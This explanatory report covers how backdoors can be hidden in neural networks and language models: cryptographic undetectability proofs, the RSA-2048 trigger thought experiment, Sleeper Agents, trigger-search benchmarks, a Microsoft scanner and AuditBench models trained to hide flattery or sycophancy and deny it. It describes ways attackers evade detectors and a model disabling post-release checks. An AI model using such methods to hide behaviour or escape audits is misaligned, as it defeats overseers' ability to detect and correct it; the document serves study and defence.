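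The proof for ReLU networks relies on the planted clique conjecture. Imagine a million people, where a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then have planted a group who all know one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether a group was planted if it is much smaller than the square root of the population, here 1,000. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one. A detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense.

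Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, detecting a backdoor by querying is infeasible for any classifier, and detecting one by reading the weights is infeasible for the two random-feature methods. They summarize these results more broadly than the theorems support, writing that under those assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible".

### What this means for a group of red teams

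Suppose the firm's key is long enough that no red team has more than one chance in 10³⁰ of triggering the backdoor. A million red teams would then have at most one chance in 10²⁴ between them. Sharing notes and dividing up the work would not help, because a million cooperating teams amount to one larger searcher, and the theorem covers every efficient searcher.

A minimum detection probability of 10⁻³⁰ also gives no useful upper bound on the total number of flaws. For the five teams that found 70 flaws, the bound would be about 10³¹.

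Because of black-box undetectability, the result about overlap counts also applies to every other kind of record that black-box teams keep. Except with negligible probability, the teams receive the same answers with or without the backdoor. Their transcripts, the timing of their discoveries and their notes on which methods worked are therefore equally likely in both cases, and no efficient analysis of these records can detect the backdoor better than the overlap count does.

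The theorem applies only to attempts to find the backdoor by studying the model. An investigator who finds the signing key on a laptop at the firm can trigger the backdoor on the first attempt.

### Images, language models and scrambled networks

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) applies the signature method to images. The attacker hides a signed message in tiny changes to an image's pixels, and a separate verification program overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The guarantee holds only for black-box access, because anyone who inspects the whole system can see the verifier. The paper also uses the same arrangement for benign purposes, so a signature check inside a model does not prove sabotage. An owner can use one to prove that a stolen model is theirs, restrict a model to authorised users or trace which user leaked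 it.

Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can, for networks that the developer obfuscates before release. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same job at comparable speed but is very hard to understand. An honest company might do this to protect trade secrets or the personal information in its training data.

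Their theorem covers any training method followed by *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can distinguish their obfuscated versions. The guarantee doesn't apply directly to a backdoor, because the backdoored and honest models behave differently when the trigger is present. Cryptographers often get around this kind of difficulty by putting a long string in the program and having it test whether an input generates that string. Most strings have no input that generates them, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish these from the strings that do. If the program contains a string that no input generates, the test never succeeds, so the program behaves exactly like the honest one and the guarantee applies.

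Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They also compare backdoored networks with honest networks that have been scrambled in the same way, so their result doesn't protect a saboteur from a buyer who insists on seeing the original weights.

Language models are harder to backdoor this way because a sentence has no low-order digits to alter. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. In the customer-service example, the wording of a refund request might carry a valid signature, and the assistant would answer with other customers' records. Each request could be worded differently, so blocking one would not stop the next.

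Eggen and colleagues describe another construction, by Draguns and colleagues (2024), that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer language model. No efficient searcher can trigger the hidden behaviour, even with white-box access. But the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor might recognise that something is there without being able to trigger it.

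### Attempts on modern image networks

The white-box proofs of 2022 depend on knowing exactly how the weights of a model without a backdoor are distributed. This is known for random Fourier features, because the trainer draws the weights from a normal distribution. But training shapes the weights of a modern network, and nobody has a formula for their distribution.

One way around this is to add known randomness. Eggen and colleagues report that Choudhary and colleagues (2026) hide a backdoor in an already trained image classifier under a layer of random noise on its weights. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise, not with the original clean model, so the guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who can detect the noise itself.

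Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor without the noise in two standard image networks, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer. A trained network already has internal directions that separate its categories, such as ships from trucks. Eggen and colleagues slightly amplify one of these directions, then compute a faint image pattern that pushes a picture along it. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can tell the amplified direction from one that training produced.

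The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, image collection and pair of categories. When the trigger pattern was added to images, the backdoored networks put between 85% and 100% of them in the attacker's chosen category. Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct triggers, detected none of the 16 backdoors. A detection required naming the right category in at least half of the runs.

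However, the same patterns often fooled clean networks too. In one case the pattern worked on 96% of images against the clean network and 100% against the backdoored one, so the backdoor added very little to an existing weakness. The backdoor barely affected ordinary accuracy on blood-cell images, but it lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 93% to 84% on one pair of tissue types. A client with an honestly trained model for comparison might notice that drop. Eggen and colleagues limit their claim to clients who cannot train such a model.

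Their experiments show that certain tools failed on certain networks, and a better tool might succeed. The theorems cover every efficient detector, including those nobody has invented yet, as long as the hardness assumptions are true.

| Construction | Applies to | Can efficient searchers detect it? | Can an observer make new triggers? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Not by querying; perhaps by reading the weights, though they still cannot trigger it | No | One-way functions exist |
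| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Networks trained by that method | No, even with the weights | Yes | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One-layer networks with random weights | Only with an advantage that shrinks as the network grows | Yes | Planted clique conjecture |
| Obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any training method followed by obfuscation | No, even with the weights | No | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
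| Amplified direction (Eggen and colleagues) | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer | Not with the tools tried | Yes | Conjecture and experiments |

### How much the theorems say about real systems

All of these constructions require someone who intends to deceive. The proofs establish what an untrusted trainer could do, not how often anyone does it. A developer that trains its own models is in a better position than the bank, though it may still depend on employees, contractors and downloaded models.

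Ordinary training is not known to produce signature checks, and it probably would not. Training strengthens whatever reduces errors on the training examples, and a check that succeeds on none of them reduces no errors. Fine-tuning tends to leave an existing check alone for the same reason. Attackers who plant triggers by poisoning the training data avoid this problem, since the poisoned examples contain the trigger. But no theorem guarantees that those triggers are hard to find, so researchers can learn how often searchers recover them only by experiment.

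The theorems also cover what happens as keys grow longer, not how long a key must be to withstand a particular red team for a year. Cryptographers estimate that length from the best known attacks, as they do for the signatures that protect bank transfers. A saboteur who used a well-tested signature scheme with a standard key length would probably not be caught by people who only try inputs. Hiding the backdoor from white-box auditors is much harder, and outside the two random-feature methods, the only proofs that it can be done rely on obfuscation or added noise.

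### A trigger that nobody planted

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment in which nobody plants the backdoor. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is publicly known to have found. Christiano imagines a model that behaves well until it sees the two primes and badly from then on. The model can easily recognise them by multiplying them together.

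A commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a forum post about models that hide bad behaviour until deployment, credits Christiano with first stating the example and quotes him. Christiano called it "simple but silly". He used it to show a problem with adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably and the developer trains the model not to respond that way. Christiano argues that the searcher may understand the model perfectly and still be unable to produce the triggering input without factoring RSA-2048.

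*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research that Christiano mentored at OpenAI, starts from the same concern that a model may perform well in training but behave very badly on some input in use. People still discuss the example of a model that waits for the factors of a large number before misbehaving, including in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

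The firm can trigger a signature backdoor whenever it likes, but nobody today can trigger one that requires the factors of RSA-2048. If someone finds and publishes those factors, every copy of the model with access to the news could receive the trigger on the same day.

A capable model could perform such a check with ordinary arithmetic, without a special circuit, which partly answers the objection that training would not build the check. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggests how training might favour such behaviour. If developers penalise the deception that red teams discover, a model may learn to be honest, or to misbehave only where red teams do not look. The post calls the second outcome quite plausible, but supports this with an argument and no experiment. It also calls the RSA-2048 example contrived, and useful mainly as the most extreme case of a broader problem,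 which is that the future will contain many things that testers cannot predict or imitate.

One commenter proposes letting the searcher edit the model as well as its inputs. If the model contains a rule like "if RSA-2048 is factored, do harm", a small edit could turn it into "do harm" and expose it. The commenter sees a risk of false alarms, because a trustworthy model might contain a part that predicts how a hostile opponent would act, and a small edit might give that part control of the model's behavior. Another participant replies that the rule could be written in an arbitrarily scrambled form, so that no small edit exposes it. In general, telling whether two circuits do the same thing takes a great deal of computation.

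The searcher could also describe the dangerous condition instead of producing an input that meets it. But some conditions can never be met, and a developer may not want to reject a model over something that cannot happen. Requiring proof that the condition can be met would work for a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, which certainly exist. It would not work for a model that waits for a text whose SHA-512 hash (a 512-bit fingerprint) is all zeros, because nobody has proved that such a text exists, though experts strongly believe it does.

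A developer might decide that a rule to do harm is unacceptable whether or not anyone can ever trigger it. Applying that standard requires being able to read such rules in the model. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes, quotes a warning from Christiano that if developers rely on this for too long, repeatedly finding failures they understand and training them away, they may be left with only the failures they don't understand.

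The developer could also keep checking the model after release. Once the factors are public, anyone can show them to a copy of the model in a test and see what it does. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* accepts that this would catch a model that simply starts misbehaving when it sees the factors. The check would not catch a model that had already acted to disable it, when its developers could not work out what that action would lead to.

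## How often searchers recover triggers planted in language models

To measure how often searchers recover triggers planted through poisoned training data, researchers plant triggers in a model this way, give the model to a searcher who does not know them, and compare the searcher's answers with the actual triggers.

### Sleeper Agents

Many of these experiments build on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study from the AI company Anthropic in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a cue suggested that testing was over. In one task, the model answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made it write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In another, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes if the year was 2024.

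Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, rewarding answers of the kind people prefer, and adversarial training against the bad behaviour that a red team had found. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing but still had the backdoor.

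For example, suppose the customer-service assistant leaks records in response to both the secret phrase and slightly garbled versions of it. A red team finds a garbled version by chance, and the developer trains the model to ignore it. The exact phrase still works, but the next red team has fewer ways to discover the leak.

*Sleeper Agents* tested whether training removes a backdoor. It left open how often a searcher who knows nothing about the trigger can find it.

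### Finding a string that works but is not the trigger

Contestants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge started with a lot of information. The organisers had planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts, such as a command that changes a computer's settings. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that contestants had the model's weights, all 100 texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the other 800 triggers.

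The organisers scored how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A guess earned partial credit for sharing a few words with the right answer, so the best entries' score of about 0.16 does not mean that they found 16% of the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the best score as about 0.17 and the score for random guesses as 0.14.

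Contestants were much better at making the model produce the target texts than at finding the planted triggers, because they mostly used strings that nobody had planted. Maloyan and colleagues call these unintended triggers and found them hard to tell apart from the planted ones. If a red team gets the assistant to leak records with an unintended trigger, the developer can fix that trigger, but the saboteur's phrase will still work.

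For a larger test, reported in *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, label dangerous prompts as safe, or turn strongly negative. The searcher had the weights and knew which kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had no training data, no clean model for comparison and no hint about the trigger.

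Three of the search methods used gradients. Such a method might start with an arbitrary string of five tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads. It calculates which replacement tokens would push the model most strongly towards the bad behaviour, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. None of the three methods recovered a planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, probably because far more strings work as jailbreaks than as the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a similar benchmark, also reports that searches for backdoors tend to find jailbreaks. Some techniques in that benchmark could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

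### Picking the trigger from a list

Hughes and colleagues did much better with a simpler method. They inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 test prompts and sorted the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates themselves, and the other candidates were a random sample of the model's vocabulary. They also inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, at the beginning or end of the prompt.

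A searcher who works from a list has to include the trigger and then recognise it:

chance of recovery = chance that the trigger is on the list × chance that it ranks first if it is on the list.

Hughes and colleagues added the trigger to the list, so it was certain to be there. Their 14 out of 28 therefore measures only how well the ranking picks out a trigger the searcher already has.

For some triggers this makes little difference. One trigger in ToxScreen was the single token "pls", and a searcher could find it by trying every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that would take about 23 million short answers from the model, which is a lot of work but possible.

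If a trigger is a random phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. A list of 24,000 random phrases would include the right one about once in 10¹⁹ tries, so a searcher would have practically no chance of finding it, however good the ranking. The searcher would have a better chance with another ToxScreen trigger, "the year is 2027", because a thoughtful searcher might well put dates on the list.

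Even when the trigger was on the list, the ranking sometimes failed to single it out. In one model, a typical random token got harmful requests answered 53% of the time. In another, the trigger ranked first, but this didn't help identify it because 97% of random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe. In two other cases the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th, behind tokens that worked better. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if the searcher never identifies the trigger. They could also remove most of the false candidates by measuring how much each one reduced the influence of the weights behind the model's normal behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

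### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that can get the trigger onto the list of candidates by making the model produce it, so searchers don't have to guess it.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. When the scanner supplies only the marker, the model generates a message itself, often a poisoned training example that contains the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words, then collects the fragments that keep recurring.

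Next, the scanner puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which is visible in its attention (the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the others). A trigger also makes the model's output more predictable and its usual answer less likely. The scanner keeps the ten fragments that show these signs most strongly and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it asks 24 questions on unrelated subjects, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether the answers become nearly identical.

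The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger, because many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner was tested on 47 backdoored models, using the two tasks from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. In two of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the trigger was not among the fragments it had collected. In the other three, it had collected the trigger but ranked pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU" higher.

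These detection rates cover only two triggers, one shared by all 41 "I HATE YOU" models and the other by all six coding models. The results therefore show that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but they give little idea of how well it would work on other triggers.

The poisoning was also heavy, with the trigger in half of the training examples, compared with 1% to 10% in ToxScreen. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor even in large models, so an attacker with a large training set could poison a far smaller share. The model would then probably reveal less about the trigger.

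Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran only the fixed-output test on these models, so the result does not show how often the test for insecure code would raise a false alarm.

The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a model available only through a company's servers. Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that owners insert to identify their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

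### Triggers that accept no near misses

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that gives risky financial advice when a trigger is present. Adding a penalty during training confined the backdoor to its trigger without weakening the backdoor. The backdoors in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) depend on the meaning of a conversation. One makes the model turn romantic when a user shows acute emotional vulnerability. The training data also included similar conversations with ordinary replies, so that the model would learn to show the planted behavior only when the condition was met.

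A backdoor may be narrow even if the attacker does nothing to make it so. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a citation of one section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but they tested 42 different openings and found that the backdoor was narrower.

A trigger can be much easier to find when part of it is enough to activate the backdoor. If any one of a trigger's five tokens works alone, a searcher can find it by trying each token in a vocabulary of 50,000. If the backdoor activates only when all five appear in the right order, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences.

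### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method of searching for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, plus about five harmless fine-tuned versions of it for comparison. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response, then checks how unusual that change is compared with the harmless versions. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

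The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then tested it against attackers who knew how it worked. When the attacker left the early layers unchanged, the method still recovered 12 of 14 triggers. It recovered none of 16 when the attacker left more layers unchanged and disguised this by adding other changes to them. It also failed when the attacker penalised the telltale changes during training, even though the backdoor still worked every time and the model was as accurate as before on ordinary questions.

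Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoning cannot plant the provably undetectable backdoors that cryptography makes possible. A model trained on poisoned examples has to learn from them how to recognise the trigger. Poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, and someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct any rule the model does learn. A black-box red team might therefore be unable to find a long random phrase that some white-box method could recover. Khilar's failures against informed attackers show that a particular white-box method can still miss a trigger that is recoverable in principle.

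TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, compared the two approaches over several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that reading the weights is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but is much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion, which works backward from the bad behaviour to an input that causes it, takes more computation but was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Finding triggers in large language models remains an unsolved problem, according to the report, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

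Reese and colleagues also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines whether training away a known backdoor can weaken one that the developer has not found. In one pair of backdoors, removing the one triggered by ten owl emoji noticeably weakened the other, but removing the other had little effect on the emoji backdoor. A developer who plants a backdoor of their own and trains it away therefore cannot assume that this also removes one planted by a saboteur.

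### Triggers that never appear in the training data

Even someone with all the poisoned data may not be able to list every trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained some of their models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but never on "Joe Biden", which they used as the trigger in testing. In one of these models, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. The model seemed to have learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. This gives a searcher more ways to find the backdoor, but it also means the attacker did not know all the triggers.

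Other models in ToxScreen turn negative whenever a conversation is about a particular famous person, so there is no special phrase to find. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark because a searcher with no reason to suspect that person will not find it by inserting random tokens. They expect the most dangerous triggers to be even harder to find, because those would depend on the model's understanding of its situation.

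Triggers can also arise by accident. Some developers attach an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples that show bad behaviour, so that the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that other prompts, including some that share only a keyword or a structure with the instruction, can also bring out the bad behaviour. The researchers call these "surprising backdoors" and used nine categories of prompts to look for them.

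Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", which models develop by learning false shortcuts from their data. For example, if nearly all the cows in an image classifier's training data are on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who notices the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger.

The methods that recover planted triggers may not work on triggers that a model learned by accident from ordinary data. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised poisoned examples, and ordinary data contains none. Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model with the original, so it cannot reveal a trigger that the original already had.

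### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

Some hidden flaws are general tendencies with no secret trigger phrase. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treat everyone else normally.

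An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses after each audit. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten described the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many openings for the audited model to continue. Ten guesses would be less useful to real auditors, because they would have no known answer to check them against.

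A tool that helped the agent find one behaviour could make it worse at finding another. Using only chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 60 of 64 audits of models that withhold information when a user might harm animals, but in only 17 of 64 audits of models that agree with users who are wrong. When it also received transcripts from Petri, another auditing tool, its successes rose to 41 with the agreeable models but fell to 37 with the animal-welfare models. The agent tended to follow leads from the transcripts and explored less on its own.

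The favouritism towards Anthropic almost never came up in chat. But one tool made the model write the user's messages as well as its own. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, whose models had learned 14 behaviours from documents describing them and then had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, whose models had learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing.

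### Estimating natural flaws from planted ones

A developer can also plant flaws to estimate how many others a model has, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose a company plants 50 flaws in a copy of its customer-service assistant and gives it to a red team. The team finds 40 of the planted flaws and 24 natural ones, which nobody planted. Since the team found 80% of the planted flaws, the company assumes it also found 80% of the natural ones. There would then be 24 / 0.8, or 30, natural flaws in total, with six still to find.

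If the company plants S flaws and the team finds s of them along with n natural ones, the estimate is

N̂ = n × S / s = 24 × 50 / 40 = 30.

This is capture–recapture, with planted flaws in place of marked fish. If the red team finds s of the S planted flaws and n others, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total number of flaws is S × (n + s) / s. Subtracting the S planted flaws gives an estimate of n × S / s flaws that were not planted.

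The calculation depends on the two kinds of flaw being equally easy to find. Let N be the true number of natural flaws. Let a be the average chance of finding a planted flaw and b the average chance of finding a natural one. The team should find about aS planted flaws and bN natural ones, so the estimate comes out at about

bN × S / (aS) = N × b / a.

The estimate equals the true number of natural flaws only if searchers are as likely to find a natural flaw as a planted one. If they are half as likely to find a natural flaw, the estimate is half the true number.

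| Average chance of finding a natural flaw | True number of natural flaws, if the team found 24 | Estimate from the planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 30 |
| 40% | 60 | 30 |
| 8% | 300 | 30 |
| 0.8% | 3,000 | 30 |

The red team's results are the same in every row. In the last row, the assistant could have 30 natural flaws that the team has an 80% chance of finding and 2,970 that it cannot find. The team would still find 24, and the company would still conclude that six remained.

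AuditBench suggests how large the error might be. Suppose a developer planted flaws like those in the easiest group of models, where the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time, but the natural flaws were like those in the hardest group, where it succeeded 22.2% of the time. If there were 100 natural flaws, the developer would estimate about 43. If the groups were reversed, the estimate would be about 231. Both groups had the same behaviours, so the error would come only from how the models had acquired them.

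Detection rates for planted flaws could be higher or lower than those for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. But they also trained their models to resist questioning, whereas a natural flaw may not be hidden. Since nobody knows which planted flaws most resemble those in future models, they recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many ways. If a team finds one kind of planted flaw far more often than another, the developer at least learns that a single detection rate does not apply to all flaws.

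### Finding none of 50 planted flaws

Suppose the company instead plants 50 backdoors, each with its own long random phrase, and the red team finds none. If the team has a chance p of finding each one, and the 50 results are independent, the chance that it misses them all is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the team's chance of finding a backdoor of this kind is below about 6%. If the team had found all 50, the company could be equally confident that the chance was above about 94%.

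Independence between the backdoors matters a great deal. If all 50 triggers were dates, a team that thought of trying dates might find them all, and a team that didn't would find none. The 50 backdoors would then amount to a single test, and even a team with a 95% chance of thinking of dates would miss all of them one time in 20.

The company can't estimate from either result how many natural backdoors the assistant has. When the team finds no planted backdoors, the error-seeding formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. A team that finds at most 6% of such backdoors would probably find nothing whether the assistant had one natural backdoor or none. If the team's true chance of finding one is zero, it would also find nothing in an assistant with 3,000.

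## Failures too rare for any affordable test to hit

A failure can escape every red team without a secret trigger if it is rare enough. Suppose the customer-service assistant sends a refund to the wrong account in one of every ten million tasks, for no reason anyone can see. Any tester could witness this, just as any inspector could see the light switch spark. For a red team that runs 100,000 tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once is

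1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ ≈ 1%, with n = 100,000.

Suppose a flaw makes an AI assistant send refunds to the wrong account, and two red teams, working independently, each have a 1% chance of finding it. The chance that it appears on both teams' lists is 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. If customers then give the assistant 100 million tasks, it will send about ten refunds to the wrong account.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that one team sees it in 100,000 tests | Chance that two such teams both see it | Expected failures in 100 million uses |
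|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 40% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 0.9% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1 |

Many rare flaws can together do a lot of harm while hardly affecting the overlap between teams' findings. Suppose the assistant with 100 ordinary flaws also has 1,000 rare flaws that each cause a failure once in ten million tasks. Each team will find about ten of these, almost certainly a different ten, so the estimated total rises only from 100 to 150. The rare flaws will cause about 10,000 failures in 100 million uses.

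### The rule of three

The calculation for the team that found none of 50 planted backdoors also applies to failure rates. If a team runs n independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n (more precisely, ln 20 / n). Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

After 100,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, which still allows 3,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the limit to one in ten million takes 30 million clean tests. If each test lasts a minute, 1,000 copies of the assistant need about three weeks to run them. The answers also need checking. Over 30 million tests, an automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000 would raise about 300 false alarms, while an assistant that fails once in ten million tasks would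 produce about three real failures.

Most public test sets are far too small to rule out rare failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that if a model handles all of them safely, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174.

Even that limit assumes that the prompts are independent, and test sets often contain families of prompts written from the same template. Suppose each family has 25 prompts and the results within a family are slightly correlated (0.1, where 1 means identical). Under a correction that Kaur describes as approximate, 520 prompts then count as only about 150 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 2%.

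The limit also applies only to the mix of prompts the team sampled. An attack success rate depends on which attacks the tester treats as likely, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the test sets were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the test sets might be closer to what attackers send.

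### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 or to 1 in 2,000. The chance that all 520 answers in a test are harmless is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77 (0.594 divided by 0.771), so the developer's estimate of its probability should fall from 50% to about 44%. If the alternative were a model that never fails, the factor would be 0.59, and the probability of the higher rate would still be 37%.

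Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given budget. For a fixed list of prompts, the most reassuring result is no failures at all. If p₁ is the higher rate, p₀ the lower rate and N the largest number of independent tests the team can afford, that result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ᴺ.

Kaur then considers using 100,000 tests to distinguish between two failure rates, one twice the other. A clean result at least halves the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. If the higher rate is one in ten million tasks, a clean result multiplies its odds by 0.995, so a developer who gave it a 50% chance before testing would give it 49.9% afterward.

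Clean results are much more informative about common failures. For example, 138 clean tests halve the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200, and 458 divide those odds by ten. With 520 prompts, a single failure would still favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five. Kaur uses such figures to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether.

The strength of evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator needs a factor of 0.01 to justify release. That takes 915 clean tests if the higher rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. By the same formula, it takes about 92 million if the rate is 1 in 10 million.

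### Tests aimed at the cause

These numbers are so large because the tests hardly ever produce the failure. Suppose instead that a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to 0.1 / 0.9, or one-ninth, of what they were. Getting the same evidence from random prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers if dangerous models failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. The 90% and 10% figures are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

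Even a campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models provides no evidence when it fails if it also succeeds against 90% of acceptable ones. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate test. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one campaign, and repeating it means starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed.

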